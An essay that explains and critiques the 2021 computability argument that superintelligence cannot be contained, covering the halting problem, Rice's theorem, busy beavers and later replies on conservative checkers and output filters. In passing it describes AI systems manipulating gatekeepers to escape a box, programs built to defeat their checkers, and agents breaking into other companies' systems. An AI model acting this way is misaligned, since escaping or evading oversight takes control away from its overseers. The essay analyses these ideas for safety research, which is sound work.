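# Andrés Abeliuk and the computability argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

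## Andrés Abeliuk's career and the ideas behind the containment paper

Andrés Abeliuk is a computer scientist at the University of Chile in Santiago who studies how algorithms and people influence one another on online platforms. In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence, his name comes up because of one twelve-page article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues. Abeliuk is the fifth of its six authors. A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds in practically every field. The six authors argue that no algorithm can guarantee to keep such an agent from doing harm, because such an algorithm would also answer a question that, as Alan Turing proved in the 1930s, no algorithm can answer.

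The containment paper is an outlier in Abeliuk's work. The University of Chile's *Publications of Andrés Abeliuk by year* lists fourteen papers from 2020 to 2025, and this is the only one whose title mentions superintelligence. The rest are about subjects such as Twitter's algorithms, geopolitical forecasting and the sorting of messages during emergencies. Abeliuk and a Chilean colleague, Claudio Gutiérrez, do discuss superintelligence briefly in *Historia y evolución de la inteligencia artificial* (2021), a popular history of AI they wrote for a university magazine. They put it last in a list of six areas of ethical concern. They ask what rights and duties superintelligent machines would have, who would answer for them, and how much say they should get in human affairs, but not whether anyone could contain one.

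### Career and co-authors

Abeliuk earned an engineering degree in computing at the University of Chile in 2011 and worked until 2013 as a software engineer at Foris, in Santiago. Abeliuk completed a doctorate at the University of Melbourne in 2017 under Pascal Van Hentenryck and Gerardo Berbeglia, with a thesis on how well online markets work, and how predictable they are, when buyers see and copy one another's choices. Abeliuk was then a postdoctoral researcher in Iyad Rahwan's Scalable Cooperation group at the MIT Media Lab and a research scientist at the University of Southern California from 2018 to 2021, before returning to the University of Chile as an assistant professor.

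Most of these dates come from *Andrés Jonathan Abeliuk Kimelman*, his entry in the register of scientists kept by ANID, Chile's research agency. Other sources differ by a year or two, but the differences don't affect anything about the containment paper. Abeliuk's website dates his first degree to 2012 and his move from MIT to Southern California to 2019, and a biography from SICSS-Chile, a 2023 summer school in computational social science, dates his doctorate to 2016.

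Abeliuk's rank has not changed since 2021, and the University of Chile's electoral roll for the 2026 election of a dean still lists Abeliuk as "Prof. Asistente". In 2022 CENIA, Chile's national centre for artificial intelligence, described Abeliuk as a research associate in its "Human-centered AI" line, which covers the use of AI on social problems and ways to limit the damage AI may do to society. The 2023 summer-school biography also mentions the CENIA post.

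Three documents about the containment work list Abeliuk at three different universities, reflecting successive stages of Abeliuk's career. The preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues posted in 2016, lists Melbourne, where Abeliuk was finishing a doctorate. Abeliuk was at Southern California when the team submitted the article to the journal in June 2020. By the time it appeared in January 2021, the move to Chile was due or under way, so the journal listed Chile, while the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, still listed Southern California.

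Several of the co-authors moved in those years too.

| Author | Institution in the 2016 preprint | Institution in the 2021 article |
|---|---|---|
| Manuel Alfonseca | Universidad Autónoma de Madrid | Universidad Autónoma de Madrid |
| Manuel Cebrian | Data61, a unit of Australia's national science agency | Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Berlin |
| Antonio Fernández Anta | IMDEA Networks Institute, Madrid | IMDEA Networks Institute, Madrid |
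| Lorenzo Coviello | Google | University of California San Diego |
| Andrés Abeliuk | University of Melbourne | University of Chile |
| Iyad Rahwan | MIT Media Lab | Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Berlin |

The 2021 article gives Coviello's earlier address because, as the acknowledgments explain, Coviello did the work before joining Google. Abeliuk was a doctoral student working on online markets, and probably came to write about superintelligence through Cebrian and Rahwan. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, a 2017 conference paper on those markets by Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, lists Abeliuk's affiliation as "Data61 & MIT Media Lab", which were Cebrian's and Rahwan's institutions at the time. The containment article has no statement of who contributed what, so its claims belong to all six authors jointly.

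### Programs, machines and decidable questions

The paper's argument comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can work out given unlimited time and memory. The argument uses only a few old ideas from this field.

A program is a finite text of instructions, and its input is a finite text of data. Alfonseca and colleagues write R(D) for program R running on input D. Since a program is itself a text, one program can be the input of another. Compilers and virus scanners depend on this, as do all the proofs below.

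A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program. Its memory is an endless tape of squares, each of which holds one symbol or is blank. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. At each step, it reads the symbol on the current square. A fixed table of rules then uses that symbol and the current state to determine what the machine writes, which state it enters and whether it moves one square left or right.

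A simple machine might have just two rules. It moves right when it reads a 1 and stops when it reads a blank. If it starts at the left end of a row of three 1s, it moves past them and stops at the first blank. If the second rule instead tells it to write a 1 on the blank and move right, it will keep reaching blanks and never stop. It is easy to tell which version halts when there are only two rules, but the answer may be very hard to find for a machine with two million, even though its rules have much the same form.

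The Turing machine matters because of the Church–Turing thesis, the assumption that such a machine can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can compute. The thesis is not a theorem, since "any step-by-step procedure" is an informal notion, but computer scientists generally accept it. Under the thesis, a result about what Turing machines can't compute also applies to Python programs and neural networks.

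A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine. It takes a description of a machine T followed by an input I, and produces whatever T would produce on I. An ordinary computer is a familiar approximation, since its owner can give it a new task by loading a different program instead of rebuilding it. The containment paper assumes that a superintelligent machine must be able to do at least what a universal machine does.

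A decision problem is a yes-no question about a whole family of inputs, such as "is this number prime?" The problem is decidable if some algorithm answers correctly for every input in finite time, and otherwise it is undecidable. No amount of extra computing time makes an undecidable problem decidable. Go, by contrast, is slow to search but not undecidable. Abeliuk and Gutiérrez note in their history that a Go player has around 300 possible moves each turn, compared with around 30 in chess, which made exhaustive search hopeless in Go. But under rules that forbid endless repetition, the tree of possible games is finite, so a computer with enough time could search all of it.

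### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. The obvious method is to run the program and watch. This gives an answer if the program stops, but while it is still running, the watcher can't tell whether it will stop later or run forever.

Turing showed that no cleverer method works in every case either, and Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent result. Textbooks now give the proof in the following form. Suppose a program H solves the problem, so that for any program P and input x, H finishes and correctly outputs whether P(x) stops. We can then use H to build a new program C. Given the text of a program P, C runs H to check whether P stops on its own text. If H outputs "stops", C goes into an endless loop; if H outputs "runs forever", C stops at once. When C runs on its own text, it stops only if H output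 "runs forever", and it runs forever only if H output "stops". H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. A grid can list every program down the side and every program's text along the top, with each cell recording whether that program stops on that text. On each program's text, C does the opposite of what the diagonal cell records, so it cannot match any row, including its own. The argument does not limit how clever H is, so a superintelligent H would fail as well, provided that it is a program.

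The result is narrower than it sounds. "Undecidable" means that no single method gives the right answer in all cases, but particular cases may still be settled. In a note on terminology that appears in the 2021 version but not in the preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues explain that some programs can certainly be predicted to halt or not to halt, but not every program can. A program without loops or other repetition always halts, for example, and the two-rule machines above were easy to settle. Whole industries depend on formal verification, the practice of proving that particular programs behave correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling as one place where engineers use it.

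Undecidability does not apply to one fixed program on one fixed input. The answer is either yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. Only a problem with infinitely many cases can be undecidable. Turing's proof also does not cover an algorithm that may answer "don't know", because the proof needs an H that always answers yes or no. Both points affect what a theorem about "containing superintelligence" can mean for a particular machine.

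### Reduction and Rice's theorem

Once one problem is known to be undecidable, mathematicians can use reduction to prove that others are, without a new diagonal argument. A reduction is a proof that a method for solving problem B would also solve problem A, so if A is undecidable, B is too.

No checker can correctly report, for every program and input, whether the program will ever print the word "done". For any Turing machine T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I, suppresses anything T would print, and then prints "done". The new program prints "done" if and only if T halts on I. A checker that was right about every program would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

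The proof translates halting questions into printing questions, which shows that printing is at least as hard as halting. Translating printing questions into halting questions would not prove that printing is hard, since easy questions can always be rewritten as hard ones. The new program is artificial, and nobody at the company would ever write it. It counts only because the checker is supposed to handle every program. The containment paper's theorem uses the same construction, with harm to humans in place of the printed word.

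In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved what is now called Rice's theorem, which states that every non-trivial property of what programs compute, as opposed to how they are written, is undecidable. What a program computes is the output it gives for each input, or no output if it never stops. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. One of the paper's examples is the "password checker problem" of deciding whether a given machine accepts exactly one input. No algorithm can do this for every machine.

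Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem too loosely, as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. Some of these properties are decidable. Having more than fifty states is non-trivial, because it is true of some machines and false of others, but an algorithm can decide it by counting the states. Stopping within a thousand steps on a blank tape is also non-trivial, and an algorithm can decide it by running the machine for a thousand steps. Rice's theorem doesn't cover either property, because two programs can compute exactly the same thing but differ in length or speed.

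The slip affects part of the paper's argument. The authors offer "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as properties that Rice's theorem covers, and conclude that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived. But if two programs give identical answers, one in a second and the other in a century, most people would call at most the fast one superintelligent, and it is probably the more dangerous. If speed matters in this way, intelligence and harmfulness depend on more than what a program computes, and Rice's theorem does not apply to them as it stands. The main result about harm is unaffected, because its proof is a direct reduction from the halting problem. The claim about recognising superintelligence relies only on Rice's theorem, so it needs a definition of superintelligence in terms of inputs and outputs alone, which the paper does not supply.

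### Bostrom's control problem

The paper also has a philosophical background. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom examined how a superintelligent machine might come about and what its makers could do to keep it working in their interests. He calls the second question the control problem. It is a version of what economists call the principal–agent problem, where one party, such as a shareholder, has to rely on another, such as a manager, whose aims may differ. In Bostrom's version, the agent would be far more capable than the people relying on it.

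Bostrom sorts the possible remedies into two classes. One of them, capability control, limits what the machine can do. The simplest example is boxing, which might mean cutting the machine off from the internet and all other devices. Sealing it off completely would be safer but would leave little reason to build it, since people would want to use its answers. Any channel that can carry useful answers could also let the machine manipulate whoever reads them.

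Motivation selection tries to shape the machine's goals so that it doesn't try to do harm. One example is to program ethical principles into it, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being. Alfonseca and colleagues object that this works only if programmers are willing to install the laws, know how to, and can count on the machine never to get around them. A well-meant goal can also lead to harm when a machine follows it literally. In an example they take from Bostrom, a machine tasked with maximising happiness in the world finds it more efficient to destroy all life and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts.

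Either remedy eventually requires somebody to judge what the machine will do, whether to decide if it can be let out of the box or to check that the principles were successfully instilled. That judgement is about how a program behaves on an input, so computability theory applies. The six authors assume for the sake of argument that the engineers have everything else, including a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language, and ask whether any algorithm could make that judgement correctly every time.

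## The proof, from the 2016 preprint to the 2021 article

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one that has a program R, takes in data D about the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output of R(D). R must also be able to simulate a universal Turing machine. The definition does not require intelligence, so a laptop that runs Python and controls a printer would also meet it if its memory were unlimited.

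Such a machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Leaving the machine switched off prevents all harm but doesn't count as containment, because it also blocks harmless runs.

The authors turn this into two functions:

```
Harm(R, D):
    if R(D) is harmful to humans, return TRUE
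    otherwise, return FALSE

Control(R, D):
    if Harm(R, D) is TRUE, do not run R(D)
    otherwise, run R(D)
```

Computing Harm is the harming problem, and the two functions together make up the containment problem. The proof is about these functions, which are stricter than the definition in words. "Reason to predict" harm could mean evidence that somebody has, but Harm must return the correct answer for every program and every input, whether or not anyone has evidence.

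### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 states that the harming problem is undecidable. The proof uses a third program, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I for it:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T(I)
    run HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans() is any explicit program that harms humans and finishes in finite time. The paper doesn't specify how it harms them, and the proof works for any such program.

1. Suppose Harm exists. It always finishes, and it is always right.
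2. Choose any T and I, and compute Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)). HaltHarm is a program and the pair (T, I) is an input, so Harm has to give an answer.
3. If T(I) halts, HaltHarm reaches its second line and harms humans, so Harm returns TRUE.
4. If T(I) never halts, HaltHarm never reaches its second line. T(I) can't do any harm by itself, because a Turing machine only reads and writes its own tape. Harm therefore returns FALSE.
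5. Harm's answer thus reveals whether T(I) halts. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So Harm doesn't exist.

The proof is correct, and it shows slightly more than the theorem states. HaltHarm is a single fixed program and only its input varies, so a checker would fail even if HaltHarm were the only program it had to judge.

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that any solution to the harming problem must simulate R(D) in isolation, since the checking must not itself harm anyone. In the abstract, they give this as the reason containment is impossible. The claim doesn't follow, because reading the code is sometimes enough, for example when a program contains no instruction that could do harm. The proof doesn't need the claim either. Its five steps use only Harm's output, not how it is computed, so they rule out any checker that works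 for every program, whether it reads the code or runs it. Simulation is possible, since a universal Turing machine can simulate other machines, but a simulation of a harmless program may run forever without ever showing that the program is harmless.

A claim close to the article's holds when there is a time limit. Tomás Pérez-Acle, a researcher at Universidad San Sebastián in Santiago, builds on the article's reduction in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026). Pérez-Acle points out that a checker can always find out whether a program does something forbidden within T steps by running it for T steps. But if programs can simulate one another efficiently, any checker that is always right must spend close to T steps on some of them. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the prediction is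 wrong if it arrives before time runs out.

### A program whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture

HaltHarm is abstract, but Pérez-Acle gives a concrete case. In the containment paper's terms, it looks like this:

```
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...
    if n is not the sum of two primes, run HarmHumans()
```

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could test these numbers in order and do harm only if it found an exception. Each test would take a finite time, since there are only finitely many pairs of primes to try. If the conjecture is true, the program would run forever without hurting anyone, and if it is false, the program would eventually do harm. A working Harm function would therefore settle the conjecture, along with every other conjecture that a single counterexample could refute.

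The conjecture is still open. Pérez-Acle notes that there is no known counterexample below 4 × 10^18. In September 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker version, in which each of the two numbers need only have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (*GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*, 2026). *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), a preprint posted on 4 December, still treats the original conjecture as unproved.

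As with halting, testing can confirm that a program causes harm but can never rule it out. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps, covering every even number up to 2,000,004, and nothing happened. The same test caught harm at step 1,001 in a control program built on the false claim that every square is below one million.

As a single case, though, the Goldbach program is not itself undecidable, and a proof of the conjecture would clear it.

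### From arbitrary programs to a superintelligent machine

Abeliuk and his coauthors extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by adding Assumption 2. They assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that the possible states of the world D include every input that a universal Turing machine could run, and that the language of R contains at least one operation, HarmHumans(), that harms humans in finite time. From this they derive Corollary 3, that the containment problem is incomputable.

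If the containment problem means judging every possible pair of program and input, the corollary follows almost immediately from Theorem 1. Anyone with a correct Control function could check whether it let R(D) run and so work out Harm(R, D). But this result concerns a checker that must handle all programs, hardly any of which have anything to do with superintelligence.

The paper's title suggests a different result, about a particular superintelligent machine. In that case R is fixed and only D varies, and Assumption 2 isn't enough to prove the result. One possible machine runs any program it receives, switches on a green lamp if the run finishes, and does nothing else. It can simulate a universal Turing machine and accepts every input. Its language may well include a HarmHumans() command that its own program never uses, just as many Python programs never call Python's command for deleting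 files. So the machine satisfies Assumption 2, but its harming problem is trivial because the right answer is always FALSE.

The missing premise is that there is a method of constructing, for any T and I, a situation in which the machine would run T(I) and then harm people if and only if the run finished. Without such a method, the machine's harming problem would not be undecidable in the same way. HaltHarm is designed to behave like this. A superintelligent machine might do so if it obeyed whoever gave it instructions, or it might refuse.

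Alfonseca and colleagues skip this step by calling the superintelligent machine a "super-set of the Turing machines". They support this with Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. But the remark applies to any patient clerk, who can work through any program by hand and still decline to hurt anyone at the end, so being able to run every program doesn't make someone's conduct undecidable.

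The premise is more plausible for an AI agent that executes whatever code its users submit and can act on the results. If the agent is able to take a harmful action, no algorithm can correctly predict for every submission whether it will. The same is true of an ordinary server with the same permissions.

### Recognising superintelligence

The strength of the paper's claim that no general test could recognise superintelligence depends on the definition of superintelligence. Suppose it means answering a fixed list of ten thousand extremely hard questions correctly. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can then read an arbitrary program and always determine whether it would pass. Examiners could still ask the questions, wait for the answers and recognise any program that passes, but they couldn't always rule out a program that is still running.

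Pérez-Acle proves a general version of this point. Evidence can confirm that programs belong to a category of visible behaviour only if, for each program in the category, some finite record is enough to show that it belongs. Passing the exam meets this condition, but outperforming people at every one of infinitely many possible tasks does not. Nobody certifies human experts by that standard either.

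Alfonseca and colleagues also reject formal verification as a solution, because it works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs. They argue that superintelligent machines would be written in languages that can express any computation, and would need to take the state of the world as input to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. The point about languages is weak, because a language in which some programs are impossible to judge also contains many that are easy to judge. The point about inputs is stronger, because verifying that a program never harms anyone requires a precise description of the world and of harm, which is much harder to write than a description of a railway timetable.

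### Busy beavers

In the paper's last comparison, the authors liken containing a superintelligence to stopping a program from behaving as a busy beaver, the winner of a mathematical game. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and writes more symbols before halting than any other halting machine with the same number of states. Finding it requires knowing which of its rivals never halt, and no algorithm can determine this for every number of states.

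When the article appeared in January 2021, mathematicians knew the busy beavers only for machines with fewer than five states, as the authors state. The best five-state machine, found by Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock in 1989, writes 4,098 symbols and takes 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did.

Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, show that no five-state machine beats the 1989 champion on either count. They worked as an online collaboration, most of whose contributors have no academic post. They completed the proof in 2024 using Coq, software that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The busy beaver researcher Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the result.

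There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. The proof first removes those that differ only in the names of their states or in rules they never use, which leaves 181,385,789. It then runs these through a series of "deciders", programs that each settle some families of machines and leave the rest. The machines that halt are easy to settle because they all halt within 47,176,870 steps. For the others, most deciders look for a set of configurations (combinations of tape contents, internal state and position). The set must include the starting configuration but no halting one, and no step of the machine may lead out of it. If a decider finds such a set, the machine never halts. This method doesn't follow the machine's whole run, so it is a practical counterexample to the idea that a checker has to simulate what it checks.

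All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One, called Skelet #1, settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. Another fit no known classification until Xu (2024) proved, in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, that it never halts. Alfonseca and colleagues cite the 2003 list of unsolved machines by Georgi Georgiev, whose nickname is "Skelet".

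So people can settle individual cases of an undecidable problem, and here they settled more than 181 million. The authors allow for this in the article, in a remark missing from the preprint. They explain that the busy beaver problem may be decidable for any given number of states, but that the algorithm has to become more complex without limit as the number grows.

The problem quickly gets harder as states are added. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the six-state case as unsolved. Solving it requires determining whether a machine called Antihydra halts, a question Blanchard and colleagues compare to the notoriously hard Collatz conjecture. They also describe a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. For 748 states, mathematicians cannot prove the length of the longest run from the standard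 axioms of set theory.

The 744-state machine shows how the status of a single case can change. Until recently, nobody could have certified the safety of a program that does harm only if that machine halts. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's AI system Claude, which means that the machine never halts and the program is harmless. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

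Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that judging a superintelligent machine is "harder from a computability point of view" than identifying busy beavers, because busy beavers have so few states. But if harm is a definite event, such as a call to HarmHumans(), the two problems are equally hard in the computability sense, because a method for either one would solve the halting problem and a method for the halting problem would solve both. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, since a program with a million states and no harmful instruction is obviously safe, while the two-line Goldbach program is hard to judge.

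### From "containment" to "total containment"

The proof of Theorem 1 is the same in both versions. Most of the changes are in the text around it.

| Passage | 2016 preprint | 2021 article |
|---|---|---|
| What the abstract calls impossible | "such containment" | "total containment" |
| How the abstract describes simulating the machine | "infeasible" | "impossible" |
| Question that leads into the proof | Would perfectly reliable control strategies guarantee containment? | Could experts verify that a perfectly contained AI is safe to release? |
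| Busy beaver problem | Does a machine write more than k symbols? | Does a machine write the most symbols for its size? |
| Approximate solutions | Not discussed | Possible, with a small error rate |

The most important addition is the word "total", because it leaves open the possibility of imperfect containment. The title didn't change and doesn't include this qualification.

After Corollary 3, Alfonseca and colleagues write that researchers have made progress on other incomputable problems by accepting approximate answers, and they cite two papers on the halting problem. They conclude that, in the best case, people will have to live with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful.

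Only part of this follows from the theorem. A checker that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many cases. If it made only finitely many mistakes, its makers could correct them all with a list of exceptions, and the theorem rules out a checker that makes none. But an error rate also depends on how often each case comes up, and the theorem involves no frequencies. Infinitely many mistakes can still be a vanishing share of all cases, just as square numbers are a vanishing share of whole numbers. And if people run only the kinds of programs that the checker can handle, its error rate in use is zero.

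The passage also fails to distinguish between two very different mistakes. Approving a harmful program could be catastrophic, while refusing a harmless one only means losing a useful program. Theorem 1 doesn't rule out a conservative checker, which approves only programs it can show to be safe and so never approves a harmful one. All of the unavoidable errors could therefore be refusals of harmless programs. Such a checker would refuse the Goldbach program, with little harm to anyone. It would still fall short of total containment as defined in the paper, which requires Control to let every harmless program run.

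Pérez-Acle measured how often a simple test goes wrong, using 2.2 million random programs and leaving out those whose true status remained unknown. Only 1.6% of the programs ever performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, watching for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but watching for 128 steps missed none at any length. Checkers did much worse against programs written to defeat them individually. Of eight checkers, only the one that ran the program for the full time allowed succeeded, and the seven faster ones failed at every time limit. A superintelligent machine trying to get past its checker would be more like these programs than like a random one, so a low average error rate would be little evidence that the checker could stop it.

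In both versions of the paper, the authors concede that people run billions of programs on connected machines without any formal guarantee of safety. Nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a chain of events that ends with the transmission of missile launch codes, yet people use their phones every day, confident "for all practical purposes" that it won't. The authors say it is "not obvious" that superintelligence would be safe in the same practical sense, and they accept that computability theory can't settle the question. They doubt it because programs that learn can change their behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee, which has nothing to do with the halting problem.

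## Headlines and objections, 2016 to 2026

The containment paper first made news in July 2016, when the technology site Motherboard covered the preprint. Motherboard wrote that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI because a container would have to simulate a machine that already simulates everything else. The paper's proof is different and needs no simulation. Motherboard added that the result was only theoretical, and that people might still make an AI behave well even if no algorithm could predict it. Alfonseca was less hopeful, and told the site by email that nobody could feasibly make sure a superintelligence would never cause harm.

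Wider coverage followed the Max Planck Society's press release of January 2021. In the journal abstract, the six authors call "total containment" impossible "in principle". The release's headline omitted "total" and "in principle" and replaced containment with control. Articles such as TNW's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) carried the same message. Fernández Anta's institute in Madrid, IMDEA Networks, published much the same text under a milder headline, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2021). All this coverage quotes only Alfonseca, Cebrian and Rahwan, not Abeliuk.

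In the release, Rahwan says that a containment algorithm could "inadvertently halt its own operations", so that nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. This doesn't match Theorem 1, under which no checker can both always finish and always be right. A checker that has finished gives a verdict, but people may have no way to tell whether one that is still running will ever finish. They could keep the AI switched off while they waited, which would make the checker useless in that case but not dangerous.

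Alfonseca gave a milder summary in an email for Synced's article *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?*, also in early 2021: "It can be controlled in some cases, but not all." That is much closer to the theorem. Alfonseca added that, by experts' estimates, AI as capable as people in many fields might take another century or more, and might never arrive. A century now looks far too long, since less than six years later AI agents can write and run their own programs and have broken into another company's systems.

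### Particular programs and arbitrary ones

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk worried that readers of such headlines would dismiss formal verification and AI safety research as futile. In their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), they point out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, anyone can predict the behavior of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops.

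The analogy shows that proofs of safety are possible, but not that one exists for the machine people want to build. Nobody can currently certify the program that does harm if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, even though it too is one particular program. The Cambridge answer is that such programs take deliberate effort to write and engineers almost never have to deal with them.

CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. It argues that engineers could build one that doesn't, and that a superintelligence would have little reason to run them anyway, since it would choose routines likely to finish and to help with its task. Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected such restrictions in the article because they think a machine limited in this way would not be useful enough.

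Developers have since moved closer to what the paper assumed, and AI agents now routinely write and run their own code. But an agent could run any program on a computer with no outside connection and then choose only from a short list of harmless actions. Such an agent would be easy to prove safe, though it might not be very useful.

I think the stronger reply to Cambridge is a different one: engineers don't write modern AI systems line by line.

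Developers train AI systems and often can't explain how the result works. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that people fortunately don't have to control a finished machine whose workings are a mystery, because if they did, "we would be toast". Fox replies that many deep-learning models are already black boxes. That is a serious worry, but it comes from how people build these systems, not from the halting problem.

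According to Fox, Roman Yampolskiy also accepts that the task is not to judge arbitrary machines. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, is one of the best-known pessimists about controlling superintelligence, and Alfonseca and colleagues cite his advice never to let an AI out of its box. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, lists the premises of his reasoning, several of which do not depend on computability. One is that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more. Another is that a self-modifying system could store parts of its code elsewhere in its environment, so guarantees about it would not last.

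### Refusing whatever the checker can't clear

Theorem 1 doesn't rule out conservative checkers, which approve only programs they can show to be safe and are already in use. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is the eBPF verifier, which examines small programs before they run in the core of an operating system and rejects any it can't prove safe. Another is proof-carrying code, where each program must come with a proof of its safety that is routine to check, even though it may be very hard to find.

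But every conservative checker also refuses some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a program for any given checker. The program runs the checker on its own code and does harm if the checker approves. A conservative checker never approves a harmful program, so it can't approve this one. The program therefore never does harm, and the checker has refused a safe program. The program is only slightly longer than the checker. Adding it to a list of exceptions produces a new checker, which refuses a different safe program for the same reason.

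*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a similar result for AI agents. Any certification method fixed in advance will fail to certify some safe agents, possibly even ones whose behaviour is trivially safe.

The theorems don't determine how many useful programs a checker will refuse. Pérez-Acle ran several sound methods on all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language, and they settled the safety of 98.2%. A cruder rule, which accepted only machines with no forbidden action anywhere, approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

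A checker that approves only programs it can prove harmless might approve almost nothing like a superintelligence, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a large neural network acting freely in the world won't hurt anyone. It might then be little more useful than a checker that refuses everything, which also never approves a harmful program. The limits of current verification methods are the best defence of the paper's pessimism, but those methods could improve.

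### Traits that depend on how a machine works

Fox mainly objects to the paper's use of Rice's theorem. Fox calls any set of machines a "trait", and calls a trait semantic if machines that compute the same thing either all have it or all lack it. Rice's theorem applies only to semantic traits.

Fox suspects that intelligence is not semantic, because it depends partly on speed. Fox argues similarly about containment, which Fox defines as not leaking dangerous information. One machine might write a secret on its tape and erase it before giving a harmless answer, while another gives the same answer without ever writing the secret. Anyone watching the tape could steal the secret from the first machine, so the two differ in containment even though they compute the same thing.

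Fox accepts, however, that harm is undecidable under the definition Alfonseca and colleagues use, which Fox reads as covering only a machine's outputs. Fox even expects containment to be undecidable under the broader definition. As evidence, Fox cites role-playing experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing an AI, persuaded the human gatekeeper to let it out in three of five attempts. But those experiments are about human persuasion and don't bear on whether an algorithm exists.

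A direct reduction, which doesn't need Rice's theorem, is more convincing. Suppose a program runs T(I) without writing any secrets, then publishes a secret when T(I) finishes. The program leaks if and only if T(I) halts, so no checker can correctly judge every such program.

Requiring speed does make superintelligence decidable if the test is finite. For example, if superintelligence means answering ten thousand set questions correctly within an hour each, an examiner can run any program for ten thousand hours and always reach a verdict. But if it means answering questions of every length promptly, it is undecidable again. Any program that passes with some time to spare can be changed so that, on a question of length n, it first runs T(I) for n steps and stalls if T(I) has halted by then. The changed program passes if and only if T(I) never halts.

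### Machines that always halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, the Brazilian researchers Melo, Máximo and two colleagues (2024) agree that no algorithm can judge every possible AI system, and propose building safe ones from the start. Engineers would begin with a few components proven safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. The system would also have to stop after a finite number of steps. In the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the researchers compare this requirement to mortality.

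They assume a "judge", a computable function that takes an input and the AI's output and returns whether the output is acceptable. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always stops. If its inputs are L bits long, there are 2^L of them, and a computer could in principle run the network on each one and pass every output to the judge. This is infeasible in practice because even a text of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, allows about 10^2408 possible inputs.

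Melo and colleagues also make a broader claim, that guaranteeing a system will halt makes its other properties decidable. This is false if inputs can be of any length. A counterexample, adapted from one of Pérez-Acle's proofs, takes a whole number n as its input:

```
Delayed(n):
    run T(I) for n steps
    if T(I) has halted by then, output "harm"
    otherwise, output "safe"
```

This program halts on every input, but it outputs "harm" for some n if and only if T(I) halts. A checker that worked on every program of this kind would solve the halting problem. The argument by Melo and colleagues therefore needs a limit on input length as well as a guarantee of halting. Real AI models have such a limit, so the obstacle for them is the very large number of possible inputs.

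Their other suggestion, a filter, is more practical. The system runs the network, passes the output to the judge, and substitutes a harmless stock reply if the judge rejects it. Because nobody has to predict the network's behaviour in advance, this works for inputs of any length, as long as the network and the judge both finish. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing a judge that can recognise harm.

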